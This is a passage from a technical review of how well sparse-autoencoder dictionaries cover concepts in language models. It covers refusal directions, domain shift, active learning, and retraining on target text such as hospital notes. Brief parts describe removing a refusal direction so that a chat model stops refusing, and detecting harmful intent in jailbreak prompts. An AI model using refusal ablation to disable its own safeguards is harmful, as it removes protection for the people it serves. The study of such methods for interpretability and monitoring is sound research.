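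The chat SAE rebuilt the refusal direction much more accurately than the web-text SAE, and with far fewer latents. Each reconstruction used the top $k$ latents ranked by the size of $c_i$, with their weights refitted to bring the sum as close to $r$ as possible. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat SAE.

The latents also differed in meaning. The chat SAE's top two latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and its third fired at the end of harmless ones. The web-text SAE's top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's responses, and its second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

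Finally, they gave the model 100 harmful instructions while removing one direction at a time at every layer and token. For each SAE, they chose the latent whose direction was closest to $r$. Removing the chat SAE's latent stopped more refusals than removing the web-text SAE's, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself. The web-text latent seemed to represent harm in general, since it fired on words like "bomb". This fits the frequency argument, because web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions to an assistant.

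To compare the effects of training data and model version, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, using the same two sets of tokens. The SAE trained on the base model and chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model and web text, and it had a single latent closer to that direction. So for this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the model version.

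The study covers one small model and one SAE per combination, so the exact ratio of 32 to 1 could partly reflect the random seed. But the chat-trained SAE had an advantage for both versions of the model. The frequency rule predicts that a much wider web-text SAE would have a refusal latent, but the study leaves this open.

### A procedure for other concepts

The same test works for any concept that someone can label. The following steps extend it with checks from other studies.

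1. Collect examples from the target domain with and without the concept, as alike as possible in every other way. For a drug, these could be pairs of hospital notes that differ only in whether the patient takes it. Any other difference becomes part of $r$. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who tested SAEs at Google DeepMind in 2025, found that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues checked for such confounds by matching examples on other properties. This lowered the AUC of their best latent from 0.91 to 0.79.

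A small sample also makes the dictionary look worse than it is, because it adds noise to $r$ that a few latents can't reconstruct. If $V$ is the variance of the activations within each group, $n$ independent examples per group add noise with an expected squared length of $2V/n$. When $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is a tenth of $V$, the noise has 20% of the squared length of $r$ with 100 examples per group, and 2% with 1,000. Close pairs reduce the noise because their shared content cancels.

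2. Encode every activation first and subtract afterwards. Feeding $r$ straight into the encoder looks simpler but gives misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found with a direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. The latents that fired on this direction were nearly the same as those that fired on a vector of zeros, and the strongest had activations of 95 and 89. The direction is much shorter than a real activation, so the encoder's constants dominate. Scaling it up did not help, because the subtraction had also removed components common to all activations, which those constants offset. The encoder can't output negative values either, although 51% of the latents active on the prompts were more active on those without corrigibility.

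3. Rebuild $r$ from 1, 2, 4, 8 and more latents, choosing them on half the examples and scoring on the other half. Do the same with a reference dictionary and with random directions. The random control matters because a large dictionary always contains something that points roughly the right way. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,000 dimensions, the best one accounts for about 1% of the squared length of $r$, but the best 32 together account for roughly a quarter. A partly random SAE makes a stricter control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, such SAEs scored 0.69 on classification from a few latents and 0.73 on editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72 on both for fully trained ones.

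4. Train linear probes for the concept on the activations, on the reconstructions, and on the best few latents. The table gives the likely explanation for each pattern of results.

| Activations | Reconstructions | Best few latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary covers the concept |
| Works | Works | Fails | The concept is spread over many latents |
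| Works | Fails | Fails | The dictionary loses the concept |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model lacks the concept or does not store it linearly |

5. Remove the latents from the model's activations and measure the effect on its behaviour. Compare this with removing $r$ and with removing other latents of similar density.

The neutrino study shows why the last two steps are necessary. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an SAE on the final-layer activations of PolarBERT, a model that estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. The SAE explained 99.4% of the variance in these activations. Replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions changed the estimated direction by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when replacing them with their mean. Yet no latent passed the tests for whether an event's light pattern was elongated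 or compact. Linear probes did predict measures of this shape, with an R² of 0.46 to 0.65.

They also found no latent for an event's depth in the dictionary for the detector's final layer, but the same training recipe at layer 2 produced one with an AUC of 0.99. A concept missing from one layer's dictionary can be easy to find at another layer, so it is worth testing several layers before concluding that a model lacks the concept.

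One of the latents that passed fired on bright events with little noise, but removing it changed the error of the estimated direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents of similar density. The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict how wrong the estimated direction would be, and this output did depend on the latent. A concept may matter for one of a model's outputs but not another, so the intervention has to measure the behaviour of interest.

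### Latents from one domain in another

Three studies from 2025 all found that a latent identified on an existing dataset often fails when used on new text.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered. They used public SAEs with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2. They chose latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, and tested them on four other datasets. On SQuAD, the best latents reached about 80% accuracy and a linear probe about 90%.

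Results on the other datasets varied widely. Some of the chosen latents matched the probe on IDK, which has SQuAD-style questions, and several worked well on equations with missing variables. The chosen latents did badly on the yes/no questions in BoolQ. The linear probe was also unreliable and did badly on questions about celebrities. Combining more latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the new datasets.

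Their most useful finding for coverage came from layer 20, where the SAE had good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. A latent that stops working in a new domain is therefore weak evidence of a gap, because the concept may have a different latent there that only a new search with labels from that domain can find.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* includes eight tests in which the prompts changed between training and testing, for example by switching language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations usually did better than a probe on SAE latents. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and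 did not fire on French.

The researchers suspected that the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents, so they asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on the "living room" task by only 0.024. Most of the drop in AUC occurred because the relevant latents did not respond to the translated text. The researchers did not search for a separate French latent, so the result could reflect either a coverage gap or a concept split across latents by language.

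*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that even a latent that works in the new domain may cover only part of the concept. A test for the concept of a particular drug should therefore include its brand names, abbreviations and misspellings as well as its most common name.

The DeepMind experiment comes closest to directly measuring what a dictionary loses. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts combined harmful and harmless requests with several jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. The new test set used different datasets and jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a passage in capital letters.

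A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both sets, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new one. Probes on single latents could not fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and worked on similar ones, but did clearly worse on the new set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe.

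A linear probe on the SAE's full reconstructions shows whether the information is missing or spread over many latents. The next table shows how much worse this probe performs than a probe on the activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions lost almost nothing on familiar prompts and much more on the new ones, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed the problem. But fine-tuning on chat data reduced the loss on the new set by only about a fifth, so most of that loss may not be a coverage gap, meaning a loss that more target data would repair. Even adding the harmful prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

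### Fifteen dictionaries for one concept

A low FVU on the target is also a poor predictor of which dictionary will pass an intervention test. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares 15 dictionaries on the same concept. The model, AION-1, learned from images, spectra and catalogue data on more than 200 million astronomical objects. One of its inputs is a map of where the survey's software detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels while leaving the image unchanged reduced the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%.

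The concept is roughly "there is an object at this position". As with refusal, its direction is a difference of means, here between activations with the correct map and activations with the shifted one. Adding this direction back to the activations should restore some of the lost brightness, and Kendiukhov measured the share restored. For each SAE, he then replaced the plain difference with a direction of the same length, built from the latents that differed most between the two conditions.

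The SAEs had between 2,048 and 32,768 latents, with 16, 32 or 64 active on average. The table lists five of them and the baselines.

| Direction built from | FVU | Brightness restored |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 latents, 64 active (lowest FVU) | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| 32,768 latents, 16 active (highest FVU) | 6.7% | 74.7% |
| 2,048 latents, 32 active, seed 0 | 4.9% | 62.8% |
| 2,048 latents, 32 active, seed 1 | 4.9% | 63.9% |
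| 2,048 latents, 32 active, seed 2 | 4.9% | 45.5% |
| Difference of means | | 64.3% |
| Principal components | | 68.1–73.4% |
| Random direction | | 13.4% |

Across the 15 SAEs, the correlation between FVU and brightness restored was about +0.3, so worse reconstruction went with slightly better control, though 15 SAEs are too few to make much of that. The SAE with the highest error restored the most brightness. Three SAEs with the same FVU differed by 18 points in brightness restored because of the seed alone. Thirteen of the 15 did worse than the plain difference of means, which takes one subtraction to compute.

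Kendiukhov trained the dictionaries on activations from both conditions, so these differences do not come from missing target data. But they mean that a fair comparison between an old dictionary and a reference needs several seeds here too. Some of the spread may also come from the choice of latents, since Kendiukhov picked them by how much their activations differed, not by their effect on the output, and tested only one layer.

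### Limits of the test

The person who labels the examples decides what the concept is, and the model may divide things up differently. Smith and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for their results. For example, "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many things the model represents separately, in which case an ideal dictionary would have no single latent for it.

Interpretability researcher Sam Marks went further in a public exchange with the DeepMind team, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers on new data. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers should depend on a few concepts more than it tested SAEs. A DeepMind researcher replied that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but that such a large gap meant the SAEs had not found the right concepts, whatever the reason.

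Marks's objection is convincing for probes on a few latents, but it does not apply to the probe on the full reconstructions, because a complete dictionary would reconstruct the activations exactly. The drop of 0.048 is therefore better evidence of missing information than the failure of any single latent. Intervention also helps with the problem of labels. Human labels define the refusal direction too, but removing that direction stops the model from refusing, so the model does use something close to it.

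Interference between concepts can also make a linear probe fail on a concept that the model does represent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that new combinations of concepts expose this problem. For example, suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, along directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ that are 120 degrees apart, and exactly two concepts are present at a time. A probe for concept 1 trains on positive examples with concepts 1 and 2 and negative examples with concepts 2 and 3. The natural weights, $u_1 - u_3$, separate these examples perfectly.

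Now the target domain contains concepts 1 and 3 together, with strengths $a$ and $b$. The probe's score is $1.5(a - b)$, so it detects the first concept only when that concept is stronger than the third. If the strengths have the same distribution, it is wrong half the time. No linear probe would be right on all three combinations, because the activations that contain the first concept fill two thirds of the plane. A search for the two directions that make up each activation would still find the concept.

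The last limit is that someone has to name the concept before testing for it. This suits a researcher who wants to study refusal or a particular drug, but the test can't detect a gap for a concept that nobody thought to list. A dictionary can turn up concepts without a list. In the neutrino study, the SAE had latents that varied with the direction an event came from, which the researchers had not specified in advance. None of these latents passed the selectivity tests, but a probe would never have suggested them. If the old dictionary lacks a latent for something unexpected in the hospital notes, neither its latents nor a list of known concepts will reveal the gap.

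## Choosing badly represented inputs for further training

Measuring reconstruction error doesn't require a list of concepts. If hospital notes contain something that nobody thought to test for, the dictionary's error still rises on the tokens where it occurs. One could therefore repeatedly find the inputs that the dictionary reconstructs worst and train on them.

### Active learning without labels

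This proposal is a form of active learning, in which a program chooses its own training examples, usually to reduce labeling costs. For example, a hospital may have a million X-rays but only enough money for a radiologist to label a thousand. The program picks the images whose predicted labels are least certain, learns from the radiologist's answers, and repeats the process. An early application to dictionaries, *Active Dictionary Learning in Sparse Representation Based Classification* (2014), uses both reconstruction error and classification error to choose examples.

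Training a sparse dictionary on a language model requires no labels, because each activation is its own target, and activations are often plentiful. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports training four kinds of SAE on three language models. With 5 million training tokens, the SAEs recovered nearly as much of the model's loss as with 500 million. Individual latents needed more data. For one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched those of the 500-million-token version rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

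Selecting badly represented inputs doesn't save much computation, because the language model has to process an input before anyone can measure the dictionary's error on it. Keeping one token in ten still requires running the model on all ten.

A dictionary has a limited number of latents. Training allocates them to the concepts with the largest $p_i g_i$, and selecting inputs changes the frequencies $p_i$. Suppose a drug name makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the notes but one in 1,000 of the chosen tokens. A latent for the drug name then lowers the training loss 100 times as much as it would without selection. Selection increases the benefit of latents for everything else it favours in the same way, including noise.

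### The loop

A complete version has six steps.

1. Set aside random samples of target and source text that the dictionary will never train on, and measure its error on both.
2. Draw a fresh random pool of target text, run the language model on it, and give each token or passage a score.
3. Choose the highest-scoring part of the pool, such as the top 10%, and mix in some randomly chosen target and source text.
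4. Train the dictionary on the mixture.
5. Measure the error on the two held-out samples again, at the same L0 as before.
6. Return to step 2. Stop when the target error falls by less than the difference between two random seeds, or when the source error rises above a limit chosen in advance.

The held-out samples must be random because error on the chosen inputs overstates progress. This dictionary does worst on those inputs, so almost any change to it will lower their error somewhat. Even a dictionary trained on the old data from a different seed would probably do a little better on them. The source sample is for detecting forgetting, since a latent that comes to represent a drug name may have represented something else before.

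### What to score

The choice of score determines what the loop learns. The table compares the candidates.

| Score | Needs, besides the activation | Tends to favour wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | The dictionary | Very long activations, and inputs that no dictionary reconstructs well |
| FVU of a passage | The dictionary and the mean activation | Hard inputs, and passages that happen to contain no very long activations |
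| Increase in spliced loss | Another run of the model's later layers | Tokens that follow a badly reconstructed one |
| Energy score | The dictionary and its source densities | Inputs that strongly activate rare latents, which may be well represented |
| Error-norm probe | A probe fitted on source text | Inputs that resemble the source's difficult ones |
| Distance to known domain examples | A few examples and a way to compare texts | Text on the right subject that the dictionary already represents |
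| Excess error | A reference dictionary | Little, but it misses whatever the reference also lacks |

Very long activations can inflate raw error and lower FVU. At some layers of Qwen3-8B, a few tokens with very long activations account for nearly all the reconstruction error, so choosing inputs by raw error would select hardly anything else. A low FVU can hide errors elsewhere. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, almost all of which lay along a single direction. The SAEs reconstructed that direction nearly perfectly but left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained.

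A loop that selects by FVU would therefore pass over a passage with one very long activation, even if the dictionary represented the other tokens badly. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before measuring. Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler fix, but it doesn't always work. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, while in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%.

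Spliced loss can give a token a high score because earlier tokens were reconstructed badly, since the attention modules after the splice read those reconstructions. Replacing one token's activation at a time would avoid this, but it takes a separate run for each token.

The error-norm probe is more useful as a baseline than as a score. Subtracting its predicted error from the actual error leaves the part that is new to the target distribution, although notes with scanning errors could still score high.

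### An example with four kinds of token

Suppose a pool of 1,000 tokens from hospital notes contains four kinds of token, including words that a scanner garbled and line breaks with very long activation vectors. The error is the average squared error per token, and the reference is a dictionary of the same size trained on other notes.

| Kind of token | Number | Squared distance from the mean | Old dictionary's error | Reference's error | Excess error |
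|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 900 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Drug names without a latent | 60 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Garbled words | 30 | 100 | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| Line breaks | 10 | 10,000 | 300 | 298 | 2 |

The loop can train on 40 of these tokens. The next table shows which tokens each score selects and their total excess error, a rough measure of how much training on them could help.

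| Score | Tokens chosen | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 10 line breaks, 30 garbled words | 50 |
| Error relative to distance from the mean | 30 garbled words, 10 drug names | 330 |
| Excess error | 40 drug names | 1,200 |
| Random choice | Mostly ordinary words, 2 or 3 drug names | About 110 |

Choosing tokens by raw error works worse than choosing them at random here. All the chosen data would be garbled words and line breaks, which make up 4% of the notes, so the dictionary would devote latents to fitting noise. Later rounds would choose the same kinds of token again, because training hardly reduces their error.

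Using excess error doesn't rule out garbled words in advance. If the reference had learned a latent for scanning errors and reconstructed the garbled words well, those words would have high excess error and the loop would choose them.

### Error that training cannot remove

The main objection to the loop is that real activations may be more like the garbled words than the drug names. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, and by their fitted curve, about 60% of the error of an SAE with 16,384 latents would remain however large the SAE. If this remaining error is concentrated on certain tokens, a loop that selects by raw error will keep selecting them.

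The objection is weaker when the domain is very different from the general text that curve is based on. O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs explained much more of the variance on medical text than general SAEs of the same size, so training on medical text could remove much of the general SAEs' error there.

Even so, the loop needs a way to tell learnable inputs from the rest. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, solve this problem for classifiers. They ask which labelled example would most improve predictions on a held-out set $H$, if the model trained on it next. Let $D$ be the data so far, and let $L(x,y \mid D)$ be the loss on an example $x$ with label $y$ for a model trained on $D$. Since the loss is a negative log probability, Bayes' rule gives

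$$\log p(H \mid D, (x,y)) = \log p(H \mid D) + \underbrace{L(x,y \mid D) - L(x,y \mid D, H)}_{\text{reducible loss}}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the best example is the one with the largest reducible loss, which is the model's current loss on that example minus the loss it would have if it had also learned from the held-out set. A mislabelled image has a high current loss, but learning from other images would not make the wrong label easier to predict, so its reducible loss is low.

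Computing the second loss exactly would mean retraining after every choice, so Mindermann and colleagues train one small model on the held-out set alone and use its loss throughout. On handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from a calculation that takes much more compute. The method still worked well, as these final accuracies show.

| Dataset | Highest loss | Random | Highest reducible loss |
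|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 (more classes) | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| Clothing-1M (images from the web) | 65% | 70% | 72% |

On Clothing-1M, selecting by reducible loss reached 69% accuracy in 2 passes through the data, while random selection needed 30 passes. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applies the same idea to text, again with a small proxy model.

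For a dictionary, the equivalent of reducible loss is the excess error over a reference:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}_S \rVert_2^2 - \lVert x - \hat{x}_R \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_S$ is the reconstruction by the dictionary in the loop and $\hat{x}_R$ is the reconstruction by the reference. A full-sized reference could itself serve as the new dictionary, so the loop makes sense only if a small reference, trained on a modest random sample of the notes, ranks inputs well enough. Evidence from classifiers is encouraging, but nobody seems to have tested this for dictionaries.

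A small reference is also likely to lack latents for rare concepts. Its error on them would then be high, and the score would not distinguish them from noise. Mindermann and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they removed 94% of the examples from 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Their method chose somewhat fewer examples of those classes than random selection did. This is sensible for a classifier that will rarely be given them, but not for someone who wants latents for rare drugs.

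Another option is to choose hard examples more often but give each one less weight, so that the average update matches random selection. One such method, which chooses by gradient size, reached 84% on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, where selecting by loss alone reached 28%. But the weights also restore the original frequencies $p_i$, so although this correction can speed up training, the objective would reward learning a rare concept, such as an uncommon drug name, no more than before.

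A third option, which needs no reference, is to group the pool by subject or document type and track each group's error on held-out text. If a group's error doesn't fall after a round of training, its share of the next round can go to other groups. This fails if a group mixes learnable and unlearnable tokens.

### Retrieval from a few examples

Another approach is to choose inputs by subject instead of error. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, for related passages. They then fine-tuned a public 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B on the 13.9 million tokens they found.

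They compared three ways of choosing passages. BM25 ranks them by shared keywords, and dense retrieval ranks them by the similarity of learned text representations. The third method uses either of these to narrow the collection to 1%, and then reranks the remainder with TracIn:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

Here $z$ is a candidate passage, $z'$ is the seed text, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the SAE's loss. A training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ by about $-\eta\,\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')$, so training on a high-scoring candidate should reduce the loss on the seed text. Choosing candidates by this score gives some protection against unlearnable inputs, because their gradients are less likely to point the same way as those of the seed text.

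Muhamed and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text with each SAE spliced in, at an L0 of 60 to 140. On held-out physics papers, all the retrieval methods beat fine-tuning on the whole web collection. TracIn reranking did best, though only slightly better than dense retrieval, and BM25 alone did worst. BM25 also transferred poorly to physics text written as instructions. Repeated training on the seed text helped on papers but hurt on instructions, which suggests that the SAE was learning the format of the papers.

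After fine-tuning on retrieved text, the SAE also had latents for more of the rare words in physics papers. Another test involved removing gender-related latents from a classifier that had learned to use gender to predict people's professions. Accuracy on the group with the worst results was 76.0% with the original SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on text retrieved using only five examples. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly eliminated the difference (89.0% and 89.5%).

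Selection happens in a single round. BM25 and dense retrieval don't use the original SAE's errors, and TracIn uses the SAE's gradients only once. Retrieval also depends on the seed text. If the seed text includes no notes that mention a certain drug, the search is not especially likely to find notes that do.

### Tilted training

Tilted training keeps the data and changes the loss, so that badly reconstructed inputs count for more. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss over a batch of $N$ tokens with

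$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on token $i$ and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and for very large $t$ it becomes the largest loss in the batch. Each token's gradient has a weight proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. With losses of 1, 2 and 5 and $t = 1$, the weights are 2%, 5% and 94%.

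The first test of the tilted loss used a tiny language model trained on TinyStories and SAEs with only 64 latents. With a tilt of $10^9$ and a batch size of 64, nearly all of the gradient comes from the worst token in each batch. The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error and lower errors on rare tokens than an ordinary SAE, but a slightly higher average error.

When the SAE was fine-tuned on the retrieved physics text, adding a tilt gave it latents for a larger share of rare words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of the tilted SAE's latents also predicted more accurately when those latents would fire. The tilted and untilted SAEs had similar effects on the model's predictions, except at very high or low L0, where tilting could raise the average loss or leave many latents inactive.

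Tilting is a soft version of selecting by raw error, so the same objection applies. TinyStories is clean, simple text, so it is an easy test in this respect. In Lim and colleagues' tests under distribution shift, tilted training on source text gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because tilting can only give more weight to concepts already in the source text.

### High-energy examples for the language model

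Suresh and colleagues tested selection by energy score, but used the selected text to train the language model rather than the dictionary. They sorted stories with typos into ten equal groups by energy and fine-tuned their small GPT-2 separately on each. They excluded the positions of the typos from the training loss so that the model would learn to read misspelt words without producing them. They then measured the loss on text with the same rate of typos from all ten groups.

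Fine-tuning on text with layer 6 energy scores above the 70th percentile gave a loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring group. At 80% typos, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring group took two thirds as many training steps to reach the lowest-scoring group's loss.

The next table shows the final loss at 80% typos for some groups. Each column is relative to the lowest group for that score, so values are not directly comparable across columns.

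| Group | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fifth tenth | 99.81% | 98.44% | 97.54% |
| Seventh tenth | 99.69% | 98.14% | 96.84% |
| Highest tenth | 99.92% | 98.43% | 97.08% |

Energy separates more useful from less useful text better than the other scores, but the benefit stops growing after the seventh of ten energy groups, and at some layers text from the middle of the range worked best. The average over all ten groups is 97.8%, so training on the top tenth instead of a random tenth would lower the loss by less than 1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, high-energy text brought minimal gains, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to typos in the model's original training data.

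These results say little about dictionaries, and fine-tuning the language model can leave its old dictionary out of date.

### Tests of the full loop

A search of preprints found no study that selects inputs by error, trains a language model's dictionary further on them, and then measures the dictionary again. The search did not cover blogs and forums, where interpretability researchers often publish first. Ghosh and colleagues also know of no earlier systematic test of whether training on a selected subset of activations can match training on a much larger set.

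Their own test selects activations for variety instead of error, using farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. At equal budgets, random sampling preserved the model's predictions better, especially when budgets were small, and usually did better on tests that edit the model through its latents. Farthest-point sampling favoured activations with large norms, but language models described the resulting latents more accurately in 79% of comparisons.

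The closest test of the loop is a much older paper, *Example Selection For Dictionary Learning* (2014), in which Tsuchida and Cottrell generated small image patches from a known dictionary and tried to recover it. In each round they drew 50,000 patches, used a score to select 1% of them, and updated the learned dictionary ten times on those. Some selection rules came closer to the true dictionary than random choice did, from early in training.

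One of Tsuchida and Cottrell's better scores multiplies a patch's reconstruction error by the activation of a given latent. It worked well when each latent was given its own top-scoring examples. But on a dictionary of letters, most rules that summed the scores over all latents did worse than random choice. Tsuchida and Cottrell noticed that these rules tended to pick similar examples. In hospital notes, the equivalent would be picking a thousand copies of the same badly reconstructed form.

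Their result may not carry over to language models. All the patches came from the same distribution, so the test involved no new domain. Selection also seemed to help less when the dictionary had many more latents than dimensions, as SAEs do. A score that multiplies error by activation is also less suited to finding coverage gaps, because it favours latents that already fire. A missing concept that activates no latents scores zero, however large the error.

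A convincing test on a language model would train several copies of one dictionary on the same number of tokens, with the same mixture of source text. The copies would differ only in how the target tokens were chosen: at random, by raw error, by excess error over a small reference, or by retrieval. Random selection is the most important baseline because it already raises the frequency of every concept that is common in the notes.

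## Retraining, fine-tuning or adding a second dictionary

Someone who has found a coverage gap and collected target text can mix that text into the training data of a new dictionary, train a dictionary on it alone, fine-tune the old dictionary on it, or train a second dictionary to supply what the old one misses. If they can't get enough target text, they can have the model write some. The methods differ in how much of the gap they close and how much quality they lose on source text (forgetting). It is harder to tell whether a method adds latents for the missing concepts, because the error can fall a long way even if it adds none.

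### Mixing target text into the training data

If target text makes up a share $m$ of the training data, a concept with frequency $p_i$ in the source and $q_i$ in the target has a new frequency of

$$p_i' = (1-m)\,p_i + m\,q_i$$

A drug name might appear once in 100 million tokens of web text but once in 1,000 tokens of a clinic's notes. If the notes make up 1% of the training mix, the name appears about once in 100,000 tokens. By the frequency rule, a dictionary then needs about 100,000 alive latents for an even chance of including it, instead of about 100 million. The web text's concepts become only 1% rarer, so the dictionary should forget little. If the notes make up 90% of the mix, those concepts become ten times rarer, and many that were barely common enough to have a latent would probably lose it.

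In September 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported using this method to improve a dictionary's coverage of biological weapons. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, had few latents specific to the subject. The closest ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts fired on discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important one fired on text about how viral particles spread. The results are preliminary, and the researchers gave no figures for the error or for the dictionary's quality on other subjects, so the results don't show what the new latents displaced.

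Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tested whether such latents are useful by training classifiers to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts. Oversampling biology text when training the dictionary improved the classifiers on all but one of the test sets. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, a classifier using a dictionary trained on a 90% biology mix had an AUC of 0.96, versus 0.90 for a classifier using the raw activations.

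A classifier trained only on the dictionary's errors did about as well as one trained on its latents. This could mean that the dictionary still missed part of what distinguishes harmful prompts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage may have left traces of every latent in the error, but they didn't investigate further.

In the synthetic prompts, instructions about academic formatting happened to appear with harmless requests, and the classifiers learned to rely on a latent for that formatting. Oversampling synthetic text makes the generator's habits more frequent, as well as the subject, so some of the new latents may represent those habits.

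### Training on the target alone

O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs, which have between 16,384 and about a million latents, without any general text. These SAEs can serve as reference dictionaries, so the extra 15 to 20 percentage points of variance they explain are an estimate of the coverage gap of Google's general SAEs on medical text.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that an apparent advantage of one architecture can be an advantage in coverage, and recommends stating each dictionary's data budget in a comparison. Here the budgets strengthen the result, because the medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens and Google's on billions.

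The latents changed too. The clearest ones in the medical SAEs included latents for femur fractures and the sense of taste. On the same kind of text, the clearest latents in one of Google's SAEs included separate latents for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

O'Neill and colleagues report results only for medical text, so they don't measure forgetting. A dictionary trained on one domain may not need to work elsewhere, but it can also miss concepts within that domain. If the model represents "this is a medical text" with the same strength on every token, the concept has no variance in the training data, so the constant vector absorbs it and no latent represents it. Such a dictionary would be useless for studying how the model distinguishes a hospital note from a news article.

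The format of the training text also matters. O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples into one format so that the SAEs would use fewer latents on structure. Real hospital notes vary more in format, and a dictionary trained on them would probably have to represent some of that variation.

### Training on the model's own output

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, address the opposite problem, arguing that SAEs trained on text unlike the model's own training data learn patterns that misrepresent the model. They prompt the model with only the token that marks the start of a text, have it generate text from there, and train a TopK SAE on about 100 million tokens of that text.

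Cho and colleagues checked whether two SAEs with different random seeds learned the same latents. On Pythia-2.8B, the two shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, and 13% to 22% when trained on three sets of instructions. On Pythia-1.4B, the shared percentage was only about a tenth of a point higher with the model's own text than with two of the three instruction sets. SAEs trained on ordinary web text from the Pile shared more latents than either group, and they shared more than those trained on the model's own text in all five models tested this way.

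They also counted "fake features", defined as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in random sequences. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer of these in five of seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 0.42%, compared with 0.53% for the SAE trained on the Pile, a difference of about 20 latents out of 16,384. The name may be misleading, since Sun and colleagues found that many latents that fire this often reflect something real in the activations.

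Finally, they trained classifiers on the reconstructions. The SAEs trained on the model's own text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons, but some of the margins were tiny, the smallest being 68.89% against 68.88%.

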